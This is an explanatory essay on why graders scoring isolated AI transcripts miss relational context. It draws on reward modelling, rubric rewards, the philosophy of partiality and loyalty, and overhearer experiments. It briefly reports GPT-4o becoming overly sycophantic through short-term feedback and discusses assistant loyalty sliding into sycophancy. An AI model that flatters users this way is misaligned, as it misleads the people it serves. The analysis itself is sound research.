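# Missing relational context when graders score isolated transcripts

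## What does a grader see when it scores a single exchange?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that developers have trained to answer people in conversation. Much of their training and testing relies on scores. A high score during training makes the model more likely to produce similar replies, and developers also use scores in testing to compare versions of the assistant. The grader that gives the score can be a human rater, a model trained to predict how good a reply is, or a language model that follows written instructions. Graders often read an isolated transcript, a single exchange or short extract that doesn't show what came before it or who the parties are to each other. This missing information is the relational context, and some qualities that people want in an assistant, such as tact and loyalty, seem to depend on it.

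A user pastes in a short story and asks, "Is it ready to submit?" The assistant names three serious faults without softening them. The user may be a stranger who first opened the program that day, or someone the assistant has coached for six months and who asked early on for unsoftened criticism. The exchange looks identical in both cases, though the reply may be too harsh for the stranger and just right for the pupil.

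### Human raters, reward models and rubrics

Developers trained both ChatGPT and Claude with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare replies. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses one public collection of such comparisons, which consists of conversations with two candidates for the assistant's final reply and a label for the one the rater preferred. A rater judging the short story exchange would read the question, the blunt reply and an alternative, then pick one of the two replies. Unless the conversation mentions earlier sessions, the rater has to imagine a user, and different raters may imagine different ones. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) connects this guesswork with a known weakness of such data, which is that raters agree on the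 better reply as little as 65 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Some of that disagreement presumably comes from carelessness and differences of taste rather than missing context.

Users sometimes act as raters too. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal. These users know the whole history of the relationship, but a rating records only their reaction in the moment. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o overly supportive, OpenAI said this happened because it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

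Raters are too slow to score every reply in a training run, so developers train a reward model on their choices. It takes in a message and a reply and puts out a number, u. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley-Terry model, sets these numbers so that the probability of a rater preferring reply a to reply b comes out as

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

The reward model's scores for two replies predict which one a rater will prefer, from even odds when the scores are equal to near certainty when they are far apart. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce replies with high scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call information "hidden context" if it affects the raters' choices but does not reach the reward model. Relational context may be missing because the rater never had it, or because the rater had it but the reward model received only the text.

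More recent work relies heavily on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a grader uses to score a reply. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics spread from testing into training. Rubrics are attractive because a developer can see which criteria a reply failed, whereas a reward model's single number hides why a reply did well.

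Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, work the method out for medical and scientific questions. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes between 7 and 20 criteria for that question. Each criterion gets a weight: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, 0.9 if it concerns a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then produces 16 replies. A second language model, the grader, answers yes or no to each criterion for each reply, and the reward is

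(sum of the weights of the criteria the reply meets) / (sum of all the weights).

The training algorithm shifts the model toward higher-scoring replies. In a variant, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. That variant did best, with a relative gain of up to 31 per cent on a medical benchmark over training on ratings without a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version with negative weights, in which a reply earns credit for avoiding undesirable properties. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that grading cost about 12 dollars in a small training run on 402 single-turn prompts, with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each.

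Suppose the replies in the story are graded with a rubric of three criteria: the reply identifies the main faults (essential, 1.0), answers the question clearly (important, 0.7), and offers some encouragement (optional, 0.3). Under the formula, the blunt reply meets the first two and earns 1.7 / 2.0, or 0.85, while a softened reply that meets all three earns 1.0. The rubric's author reasonably pictured a newcomer, but a grader that applies the criteria correctly will also rank the softened reply higher for the six-month pupil.

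A better rubric could mention the pupil's request, but its author would have to know about it. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with a fixed list of generic criteria produced a worse model than training with criteria written for each question, because the generic list left out what each question required. They also ask that a grader be able to assess each criterion "in isolation without requiring external context or domain-specific knowledge". This requirement is sensible for checking a diagnosis or a derivation, and it makes the scores easier to reproduce. A criterion such as "the criticism is as blunt as this user asked for in March" would not meet it unless the rubric also included what the user said in March.

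*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI also uses rubrics to test its models against the Model Spec, its written account of how they should behave. The test has 596 prompts, each a short conversation with its own rubric. The grader, a language model, receives the Model Spec, the conversation with the reply, and the rubric, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. The conversation can include instructions from a developer who has built a product on the model. In one item, the developer has told the assistant to answer only in a single haiku, a user asks for three, and the grader must fail any reply that goes beyond one haiku. That verdict would make no sense without the developer's message. Automatic grading can therefore take the assistant's role into account if someone includes that role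 in the material to be graded, though a short, specially written conversation cannot easily supply context such as six months of coaching.

### What relational context includes

Relational context covers relationship history, social role, and any understanding the parties have reached about how to treat each other. Relationship history is what has passed between the user and the assistant before the exchange being scored. Social role is what the assistant is to the user (tutor, adviser, employee's tool, companion), with the duties that go with it. In the pupil's case, the history is six months of coaching, the role is writing coach, and the understanding is that the coach won't soften its criticism. One of these can exist without another. A company can set up an assistant as a writing coach, which gives it the role before there is any history. A stranger can also ask for bluntness in the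 opening message, and any grader can then read that understanding in the text.

Relational context is narrower than "context" as evaluation researchers commonly use the word. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare language models. Three language models all judged that 1,881 of the queries, a little over half, needed more context before anyone could answer them properly. Standard grading is context-blind, meaning the evaluator sees only the query and two replies. In context-aware grading, the evaluator also gets information about the user, the relationship or the role. But the missing details that Malaviya and colleagues list are things like the user's expertise, location and profession, or the length of answer wanted, not the history between the user and the assistant. Their count shows that graders often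 have too little information, but not how often the missing information is about a relationship.

### When the assistant has more information than its grader

When assistants started every conversation afresh, a grader with the full conversation, including any hidden instructions, had the same information as the assistant. This is no longer true for assistants with memory. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists search through past chats and memory generated from chat history among the features users can switch on. An assistant with such a memory can take into account the request the pupil made six months ago, but a grader that receives only today's message and reply doesn't have that request and may mark the assistant down for following it.

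Information about social roles can reach the assistant through text that even the user does not see. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, says that operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can give it instructions, a persona or information in a system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation. Claude should assume by default that the user may not be able to read it. In one example, an airline's customer service assistant is told "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to," presumably because the airline wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays. A grader who saw only a traveller's question about the weather and a polite refusal would think the assistant was unhelpful. In another example, a user who claims to be a nurse asks about medication overdoses,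 and the better reply to the same message depends on the deployment. Claude should be more willing to answer if the operator has written that the assistant works with medical teams in intensive care, but should probably hesitate if the operator has deployed it as a coding assistant.

A grader's ignorance of the user is a problem when the assistant knows who the user is and fits its reply to that person. If the assistant also knows nothing about the person with the short story, it has to choose a reply that would suit the range of people who might send such a message, and a grader who pictures the same range is judging it fairly. A developer can narrow the gap between what the assistant and the grader know by passing the system prompt and stored memory to the grader, as OpenAI's test does with the developer's message.

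### The score as an average over possible relationships

A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Let x be the user's message, y the assistant's reply and c the relational context. Write r(x, y, c) for the score that an informed grader, one who knows c, would give. This is an idealisation, since two informed graders may disagree. A context-blind grader has only x and y and must therefore give the same score whatever c happens to be. The best it can do, in the sense of making the expected squared error as small as possible, is to report the average

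s(x, y) = Σ p(c | x, y) · r(x, y, c),

where the sum runs over the possible contexts and p(c | x, y) is how likely each one is, given the text. Pitis and colleagues use nearly the same formula, with probabilities that depend on the prompt alone. The reply belongs in it too, because a reply that opens with "as you asked me in March" is evidence about c.

As an invented example, suppose four in five people who send this message are strangers and one in five is a long-standing pupil. On a ten-point scale, an informed grader would give the blunt reply 6 for a stranger and 9 for a pupil. It would give a softened reply 7 for a stranger and 2 for a pupil, who hadn't asked for softening. A grader that doesn't know who sent the message would give the blunt reply the average, 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6, which is 0.6 points too high for a stranger and 2.4 too low for a pupil. The softened reply averages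 6.0.

Reward models trained on comparisons may not even rank replies by their average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these models rank replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that depends on how often a reply beats the alternatives but not on the margin. If four raters in five picture a stranger, the softened reply wins four comparisons in five, and the reward model places it above the blunt one even though its average value is lower. The Borda count and the average give the same order when hidden context adds the same kind of variation to every reply. That condition fails in the story, because one reply gains from the long relationship and the other loses.

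The squared error that remains after averaging equals the variance of r over the contexts that the text leaves open, so it vanishes if the text settles c or if c makes no difference to the score. Pitis and colleagues give a related bound for the gap in quality between two replies. The grader's error is at most the error it would make if it knew the true context, plus the difference that a wrong guess about the context makes. A grader who takes the pupil for a stranger, and judges perfectly on that assumption, puts the blunt reply 1 point behind when it should be 7 points ahead, and the whole 8-point error comes from the guess. There would have been much less to guess if the user had written "be as hard on it as you always are". But people do not reliably supply such clues. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found that, for health and financial advice, adding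 the details users say they would disclose did not fully close the gap between context-blind and context-aware scores.

The claim is that a grader cannot reliably score some qualities of a reply from x and y alone. "Reliably" here means correctly for the particular user, since a score can be right on average and wrong for nearly everyone. A more capable grader with the same two texts can estimate the probabilities better, but it cannot find out which user it has because the texts don't contain that information. The claim does not cover everything a grader might score. Any careful reader of the story and the reply can check whether the story really has the three faults, whoever the user is. Judging whether the reply should have named them so bluntly may require c.

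## Why do partiality, candor and loyalty depend on relationship and role?

The example of the six-month pupil relies on the intuition that the same blunt reply can be right for one person and wrong for another. Philosophers have debated such intuitions for decades, mostly in the context of friends and families, and psychologists have measured how far ordinary moral judgments follow them. If the intuition is sound, a grader without relational context lacks information relevant to whether a reply was good, not just whether the user liked it.

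### Partiality

Partiality means giving one person's interests more weight than a stranger's because of one's relation to that person. Its best-known defence is in Bernard Williams's essay "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976). Williams describes a man who can rescue only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man reasons that she is his wife and that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife, Williams says he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that his only thought would be that she is his wife.

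The passage suggests that a husband who must first consult a general rule is falling short as a husband. It doesn't explain why a marriage or friendship should give anyone a reason to favour one person. Lange (2022) surveys the debate and finds three main explanations, which appeal to the special value of projects, of personal relationships, or of individuals.

Samuel Scheffler defends the appeal to relationships in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, arguing that valuing a relationship for its own sake involves seeing oneself as having reasons that depend on it. On this view, someone who sees no more reason to help a friend than to help anybody else doesn't really value the friendship as a friendship, even if they claim to treasure it. Niko Kolodny (2010), in *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?*, traces such reasons to people's shared history. One act of help calls for some gratitude,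 and a long history of mutual help calls for a similar response that reflects all of it. Simon Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, objects that people who sit by a friend's hospital bed normally do so for the friend's sake and not for the friendship's. He therefore locates the reason in the value of the friend, and thinks the relationship explains why it applies to this visitor in particular.

On either view, a grader would need to know about the relationship, because nobody has the special reason without that relationship. If Kolodny is right, a grader may need to know more than that two people are friends, because the strength of the reason depends on their particular history.

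Impartialists hold that, at the most basic level, morality gives everyone's interests equal weight, but most of them still want to let parents feed their own children first. In *Morality and Personal Relationships*, Hugh LaFollette sets out the usual reply, which is that a rule letting everyone treat intimates better than strangers is itself impartial because it mentions nobody in particular. But he also points out that a racist's rule that all white people should receive better treatment than everybody else is just as general, so a rule must also pick out a morally relevant characteristic. Some impartialists answer by pointing to results. Peter Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, argued that people who care directly about those close to them, without calculating the general good each time, may do more good overall. Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006),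 in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, accept that some relationships are valuable for their own sake, but hold that both this value and the responsibilities that come with it are conditional.

Partialists and impartialists disagree far more about what justifies a parent in favouring their child than about whether the parent may do so. The impartialist position doesn't solve the grader's problem, because a grader can't apply a rule about close relationships without knowing who is close to whom.

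Suppose someone selling a piano asks an assistant how to answer a buyer, and the assistant writes, "Ask for 900, and don't mention that you have to move out by Friday." If it is the seller's own assistant, this is competent help that puts the seller's interests ahead of the buyer's without lying. But if an online marketplace has provided the assistant to help both parties agree on a fair price, the assistant wrongs the buyer by giving the same advice.

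Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is relative to a particular group and a particular respect. A person is impartial toward a group in a certain respect if their actions in that respect don't depend on which members benefit or suffer. The seller's assistant favors the seller over the buyer, but it can still be impartial among all the sellers who use it.

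### Tactful candor

Tactful candor is telling someone an unwelcome truth in the manner that the relationship makes fitting. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, offer a formula for how much softening to expect. They start from "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Criticism threatens the hearer's face, and so do requests and disagreement. The weight of the threat from an act x, by a speaker S toward a hearer H, is

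W(x) = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R(x),

where D is the social distance between the two, P is the power that the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in their culture. As the weight rises, speakers move from saying the thing baldly, through friendly or deferential softening, to hinting, and finally to keeping quiet.

In an example with invented scores from 1 to 5, the remark "Your second chapter is dull" has a severity (R) of 3. Between old friends of equal standing, social distance (D) and the hearer's power over the speaker (P) are both 1, so the total is 5. If a freelance editor says it to a new client who could dismiss her, D and P are both 4, the total is 11, and Brown and Levinson would expect her to soften it considerably. A grader who sees only the sentence can roughly estimate R but has almost no basis for estimating D or P.

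The formula describes how people soften what they say, which may differ from how they ought to. The *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, gives advice on how they ought to. Passage 4.18 advises children to remonstrate gently with their parents and to stay respectful if the parents don't listen. In 14.22 a disciple asks how to serve a ruler, and Confucius answers that one should not deceive him but should oppose him openly. A ruler is more distant than a parent and can do an adviser more harm, so Brown and Levinson's formula would predict more softening from the adviser than from the child. Confucius recommends the reverse. This may be because a minister holds office partly to tell the ruler when he is wrong, and a ruler may miss a gentle hint. A good minister would therefore tell a ruler "You are wrong to do this, and you should stop," even though it would be tactless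 for a son to say this to his father.

Confucius expects both the minister and the son to speak up. Candor always requires the speaker not to hide the truth, but how to put it depends on the relationship.

The relationship can also change what the words mean. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give the example of two friends who banter so often that each automatically takes the other's insults as jokes. An outsider who applied the norms for similar situations would condemn the same remarks. But closeness doesn't make every harsh remark kind. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, cite earlier work in which people thought it permissible for their parents to make cruel comments about their weight and appearance, but taboo for colleagues. That people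 tolerate such comments from a parent doesn't show that a parent should make them.

A relationship can affect whether a remark is tactful by giving the speaker permission, as well as by indicating how the hearer will take it. The pupil's request for bluntness is good evidence that the pupil can bear it, but it also gave the coach permission to be blunt. A passer-by who correctly guessed that the pupil was thick-skinned would have the evidence without the permission, so the same blunt remark from them could still be rude.

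### Role-appropriate loyalty

Role-appropriate loyalty means taking a person's side as far as one's role requires and no further. A defence lawyer will ordinarily tell a client under arrest, "Say nothing to the police until we have spoken." A judge who phoned the defendant before the trial with the same advice could not continue hearing the case. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the same action may be fitting for a judge and inappropriate for a litigant.

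The strongest reason for tying loyalty to roles is that some institutions achieve fairness by giving people different roles. In an adversarial trial, one lawyer makes the best case for the defendant, another argues against, and a judge stays neutral. A defence lawyer who tried to be as even-handed as the judge would leave the defendant with no advocate. In *The Lawyer as Friend*, Charles Fried (1976) compared the lawyer to a friend for a limited purpose, who may put the client first much as a friend would. Edward Dauer and Arthur Leff objected that a lawyer, unlike a friend, stops helping when the client stops paying. Their objection weakens the comparison but not the duty of loyalty, which a court-appointed lawyer owes even to a client she met that morning and dislikes.

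The words "and no further" matter as much as the rest of the definition. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer may not offer evidence she knows is false or help a client commit fraud, and she may break a confidence to prevent someone's reasonably certain death. The client cannot waive these limits because they protect the court and other people. Arthur Applbaum argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) that a deceptive act is still deceptive when a professional calls it advocacy. A role can more easily determine whose side someone should take than excuse harm to outsiders.

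Even when the role is clear, a grader may need to know some history. Suppose a lawyer refuses to call a witness her client has begged her to call, because the client told her last week that the witness is going to lie. A grader who doesn't know about that conversation could mistake her refusal for disloyalty.

### How far do ordinary judgments follow the relationship?

Philosophers pick clear cases, but in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's judgments of everyday acts also change with the relationship, and whether the change is predictable.

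Researchers described relationships by four cooperative functions. Care means giving help according to need, without expecting a return. Reciprocity coordinates people of equal standing, hierarchy coordinates people of unequal standing, and mating concerns sexual partnership. These functions make it possible to measure relational norms, the shared expectations about how people in a given kind of relationship should treat each other. A nationally representative sample of 423 people in the United States imagined the best possible version of each of 20 relationships and rated how much it should serve each function, from −100 (definitely should not) to +100 (definitely should). The average rating for care was 92 for romantic partners, 25 for housemates and 8 for a boss and an employee. For hierarchy, it was 85 for a boss and an employee and −4 for housemates.

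Next, 15 trained judges rated how much each of 86 acts would weaken each function, leaving aside whether the act was wrong. The researchers used these ratings to choose 12 acts, three for each function. A new group of 1,320 Americans, who had heard nothing about the functions, then rated how wrong the acts would be on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant rated all 12 acts within one of ten relationships. One item described someone who keeps checking their phone while their romantic partner tells a sad personal story. Another described an employee who refuses a reasonable order from their boss.

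The first group's expectations explained 63 per cent of the variance in the second group's mean wrongness judgments. Because that figure is based on averages, it doesn't measure how well those expectations predict one person's judgment. In simpler models, relational norms alone explained 30 per cent of the variance, and estimates of how likely each act was in real life explained 8 per cent. How close two people are, how much they depend on each other and whether they are related by blood did not significantly predict the judgments. A grader would therefore learn more from knowing what people expect a relationship to provide than from knowing only that the two people are close.

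The model did less well for reciprocity. Pairs of relationships with similar expectations about care also had similar judgments about failures of care (correlation 0.50). The correlation was 0.29 for hierarchy and −0.10 for reciprocity, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Earp and colleagues suspect they conflated tit-for-tat exchange, as between buyer and seller, with the looser give-and-take of friends who respond to each other's needs.

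Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, corrected the article three years after it appeared. People judged acts more harshly when they weakened several functions at once. The article had originally stated that people judged an act more harshly the more precisely it targeted a single function. The correction also revised several statistics, including the correlations for the separate functions, but left the conclusions unchanged.

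These experiments are good evidence that role matters. Participants knew little about the two people beyond a label and a brief description of their relationship, but this information shifted their judgments in a predictable direction. The shift was often small, which the researchers attributed to having chosen mild, everyday acts. The experiments didn't test the effect of shared history, because the imagined people had none.

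Every participant lived in the United States, and expectations differ between societies. Ding and colleagues compared Chinese and American participants and asked them to imagine being the injured party. In the first of three studies, 454 Chinese adults read eight scenarios, such as doing 80 per cent of a shared job but receiving only half the pay from the other person. They judged the conduct least immoral when the wrongdoer was a parent and most immoral when it was a salesperson. The other comparisons, which involved superiors and colleagues, showed no significant differences.

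The third study had 301 Chinese and 273 American participants. The Chinese participants judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more severely than the Americans did, but judged parents less severely, so the relationship made more difference to the Chinese judgments. The direction of this result deserves more trust than its size. Ding and colleagues report the same confidence interval for two studies that used different rating scales, and their American participants were on average 16 years older than the Chinese ones, so age may account for some of the gap. If the cultural difference is real, a grader could know the exact relationship between two people and still misjudge them by applying another society's expectations.

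### The tutor, the screener and the lonely user

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) extends this approach to chatbots, with an example that works like the pupil's story. A user writes that they feel incredibly lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot apologises, says they will have to change the topic because it can't discuss the user's personal life, and recommends looking into other resources.

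If the chatbot is a mental health screener in a wellness app, the reply looks like a programming error or incoherent design, because people expect such a service to provide care and it has refused. The user might well complain to customer support. If the chatbot is a maths tutor, the same reply can look like a sensible limit that keeps the lesson on topic. The user may still be frustrated, or embarrassed at having confided in the wrong place, but would find the refusal easier to understand.

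The tutor's reply is defensible, but little more. A human tutor who heard this from a pupil would probably put the algebra aside for a minute. People have some minimal duties even to strangers, including what philosophers call a duty of easy rescue in emergencies, and a tutor's role doesn't cancel them. "Other resources" is also a vague thing to offer someone who has just said that they have no one. A grader could mark the reply down for that vagueness without knowing which product it came from, but would need to know the chatbot's role to judge whether it was right to close the subject.

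The history between the tutor and the user could change the verdict again. Suppose the tutor had opened every lesson since January by asking how the user's week had gone. The refusal would then break an understanding the user had good reason to rely on, and a grader couldn't learn this from the label "maths tutor".

### Does an assistant have relationships of the right kind?

This reasoning began with human beings, and a sceptic can fairly doubt that it applies to a language model. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, argues that only loving relationships can ground special duties, and that such a relationship between two capable adults requires non-trivial desires on both sides. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, assume that AI systems are not sentient, will not be for the foreseeable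 future, and therefore lack interests and desires. Together, these claims imply that an assistant owes a user of two years nothing that it doesn't owe a newcomer. The sceptic concludes that it should treat all users alike, and that a grader who reads one exchange has missed nothing of moral importance.

Special duties also raise a concern about fairness. One objection Lange reviews, the distributive objection, is that such duties give further advantages to people who already benefit from a relationship, at the expense of those outside it. An assistant that tried harder for its established customers would be open to this objection.

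The company that provides an AI system mediates and shapes its relationships with people, which is why Earp and colleagues call these relationships "layered". The company may earn more the longer a relationship lasts, whereas a human friend does not normally have an employer with that interest. An assistant's apparent loyalty to the user may therefore serve the company, and it can become sycophancy.

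The sceptic is right about friendship, at least if present assistants have no desires. On Scheffler's account, reasons for partiality come from valuing a relationship, so a system that values nothing doesn't have them, even if the user is fond of it. But a grader may still need more than a single exchange, because "treat all users alike" can mean applying the same rule to everyone rather than giving everyone the same reply. A library that provides large print to any member who asks for it treats its members alike, even though they take home different books. Similarly, an assistant treats its users alike if it is as blunt with each of them as they have asked it to be. To check that it followed this rule, a grader has to know what the user asked for.

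In that example, the history matters for the information it contains, even if it creates no bond. A doctor covering for a colleague still needs to read the notes of a patient they have never met.

The objection doesn't undermine duties that come with a role either, because they don't depend on affection. The example of the court-appointed lawyer shows this for humans. Readers who doubt that software can have duties can assign them to the company that offered it as a tutor or an adviser. The company then keeps or breaks its word through what the assistant writes, so the grader still has to ask what the company offered.

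A role may not bring the same duties when a machine fills it. A human friend may fairly say "not tonight, I'm exhausted", but an assistant doesn't tire and couldn't honestly give that excuse. People in a caring relationship usually look after each other, whereas an assistant without needs can only give care. Reinecke and colleagues also ask in what sense anyone can repay an AI system, and how the presence of its developer affects people's sense of a fair exchange. They propose to measure these differences by asking participants, for instance, how important it is for a human teacher to encourage a student, and how important it is for an AI teacher to do so. They would repeat the question for each function, and also ask how the student should treat the teacher. The paper is a research plan and has no results yet.

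In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied the narrower question of what norms apply to models that act on somebody's behalf. Their two experiments had 2,658 participants. In the first, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated the social appropriateness of 11 ways to divide £10 between one person and another who had no say. Half read that the first person made the division, and half read that this person had delegated it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of a private opinion.

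Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice in both conditions, but they rated 8 of the 11 divisions as less appropriate when a model made them. The gap was wider for divisions that kept more than half for the person who had delegated, which suggests that people are harder on a model than on a human for favouring its principal. This can't be the whole explanation, because the equal split was also rated about 0.2 points lower when a model made it, on a scale from −1 to 1. Perhaps some participants disliked the delegation itself.

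The second experiment, with 1,505 people in the United States, used a game in which the responder can reject an offer and leave both parties with nothing. Overall, participants did not think it less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. They found it more acceptable to reject an offer from a model than from a person, but this difference was statistically reliable only when the offer gave the responder more than half of the money. Unfairness to the responder cannot be the reason for rejecting such an offer.

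In these experiments, people held models to the same standard of an even split as humans, but were less forgiving about how a model met it. A grader who judged an assistant exactly like a human agent might therefore be somewhat more lenient than the public. The games involve strangers, money and a single decision, so they differ greatly from a relationship with a tutor or companion.

### What the role can settle and what needs a shared history

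Leibo and colleagues distinguish two sources of appropriateness. Between strangers, what is appropriate depends on general patterns of approval and disapproval, which no individual can change alone. Between friends or relatives, it also depends on what those particular people have said and done, so one person's act can change it. For example, whose turn it is to buy the drinks depends on who bought the last round.

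They place AI products on both sides of this line. An assistant that serves as a tool resembles a shopkeeper, who may remember a regular customer without becoming a friend, and the norms for strangers mostly apply to it. A companion app has to treat each user as a friend or partner would, so it needs to remember that user. The two can overlap, since some developers also try to make practical tools build relationships with users.

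The kind of partiality that survives the sceptic's objection depends almost entirely on role. A grader who knows that the piano seller's assistant works for the seller can tell whose interests it should put first, whether the two have dealt with each other for a day or a year. Loyalty also depends mainly on role, but what a client has confided or decided can determine what loyalty requires in a particular case.

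The role determines less about candor than about partiality or loyalty. It can establish that a writing coach has to mention the dull second chapter. Whether to do so in one curt line or in a careful paragraph depends on what the writer has asked for, how many times the coach has raised the fault before, and whether they share a running joke about second chapters. A grader who knows only the role is therefore likely to go wrong about the individual user, especially when scoring candor.

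A shared history can also change part of what a role requires. Leibo and colleagues describe an employee and a manager who have informally agreed that the employee may leave early on Fridays to collect a child from school. The contract doesn't mention this, and a colleague who saw only the empty desk would draw the wrong conclusion. A user can reach the same kind of understanding with an assistant at work, for example by telling it to stop adding reminders about the expenses policy. But the user and the assistant can waive only what they owe each other. A private understanding between the piano seller and a neutral marketplace assistant would not entitle the assistant to work against the buyer.

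## How well can an outsider judge a relationship from a transcript?

A grader with an isolated transcript is in much the same position as someone overhearing a conversation. Psychologists have studied overhearers since the 1980s, mostly with tasks that have a right answer, which let them count mistakes. More recent experiments compare how users and outsiders rate the same chatbot conversations, where there is no right answer to check the ratings against.

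### Overhearing a conversation about shapes

In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark asked whether someone who hears every word of a conversation understands it as well as the person it is meant for. A director had twelve abstract figures, called tangrams, in a particular order. A matcher had the same figures and tried to put them in that order by listening and asking questions. The pair repeated the task over several rounds with the same figures. An overhearer attempted the matcher's task from the same words but couldn't speak. All three began as strangers, so the matcher had no advantage from knowing the director beforehand.

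The overhearers listened to tape recordings in the first experiment and listened live in the second, and they made more errors than the matchers in both. Lack of time doesn't seem to be the reason. Catchpole (2006) points out in *Interaction in dialogue* that overhearers who could stop and restart the tape did no better than those who listened in real time. Overhearers who came in at the third round did worse than those who heard the whole game.

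Schober and Clark's explanation is that partners build their understanding together. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, describe how speakers and listeners try to establish, for each utterance, the mutual belief that the listener has understood it well enough for current purposes. Psychologists call this grounding, and what the partners establish this way becomes part of their common ground. In Catchpole's example, Alice and Peter look at the same tangram. Alice sees an ice skater or perhaps a chicken, while Peter sees a ballerina or a hen. They will probably settle on the bird because it is the first description that works for both of them. An overhearer who sees neither a bird nor a dancer can't object, and Alice will move on as soon as Peter is satisfied.

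An experiment suggests that matchers do better partly because the director can respond to their confusion, and not only because the director is addressing them. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, had directors explain how to assemble Lego models, either to a builder at the same table or on a tape for a builder who would come in later. The builders with tapes made many more errors, even though the instructions were meant for them and they could rewind as often as they liked.

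Outsiders can still understand a good deal. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues showed people written transcripts from tangram games and asked them to pick the right figure out of twelve. In one experiment, 60 participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent by chance. They were less accurate than the original matchers, but most of the players' private names for the figures made some sense to a stranger.

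Boyce and colleagues then chose ten games in which the players had developed especially idiosyncratic names, and recruited 196 new readers. About half read a game's descriptions in their original order and the rest read them shuffled. Reading in order roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. The players' odds were about four times higher than those of people who read in order. If readers of a shuffled game were right 60 per cent of the time, these ratios would mean about 77 per cent for readers of the ordered game and 94 per cent for players. The second ratio is less certain because the players may also have tried harder than the readers.

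### From shapes to replies

Suppose a user and an assistant have spent weeks discussing a resignation letter that they call "the grenade". The user asks, "Is it time for the grenade?" and the assistant replies, "Not yet. Wait until they've paid your bonus." A grader who sees only these two lines might think the assistant was helping to plan an attack. The tangram experiments suggest that outsiders should misread such exchanges more often than the people talking do, and that reading the earlier conversations will clear up some of these misreadings but not all.

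The experiments also suggest that a grader should see the user's side of the conversation. Catchpole replicated a finding by Jean Fox Tree that overhearers identify tangrams more accurately from a dialogue than from a monologue. This may be because the listener's questions draw out explanations that also help the overhearer. Similarly, if a user replies "ouch, but fair" to a harsh criticism, the grader can see that the user probably accepted it, which would not be clear from the criticism alone.

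The experiments show that outsiders are worse at working out what people mean, but that is only part of judging whether an assistant treated someone well. A tangram task has a correct answer, and the matcher's advantage is in finding it. Judging the assistant's advice about the letter is different, because knowing what "the grenade" means doesn't make the user a better judge of whether to resign. An outsider who learned the meaning in one sentence might give a sounder opinion, especially if the user is furious with their boss.

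### When outsiders rate as if they were the user

The DUO dataset allows a direct comparison between crowd workers' ratings of their own chatbot conversations and outsiders' ratings of the same conversations. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) collected 314 conversations of about 20 utterances each between a worker and a language model (GPT-4o or Llama 3.1). In half of them, the worker described an emotional experience and the model played a sympathetic listener. In the other half, the model discussed a topic such as the piano and the worker asked questions. Each worker then rated the conversation from 1 to 5 on several points, including whether they liked it. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders read the full text and answered the same questions as if they had been the worker.

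Numaya and colleagues compared the user's rating with the average of the three outsiders' ratings using a Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two sets of ratings rank the conversations. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For preference, the correlation was 0.14 in the emotional conversations and 0.35 in the informational ones. For empathy, which the study measured only in the emotional conversations, it was 0.27.

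In one conversation, a user wrote about moving out west in two weeks, and the model called this exciting and asked how the user felt. The outsiders gave the conversation an average preference rating of 3.67, but the user gave it 1, the lowest possible rating. The user and the average outsider both rated empathy 4, so the user must have disliked something else.
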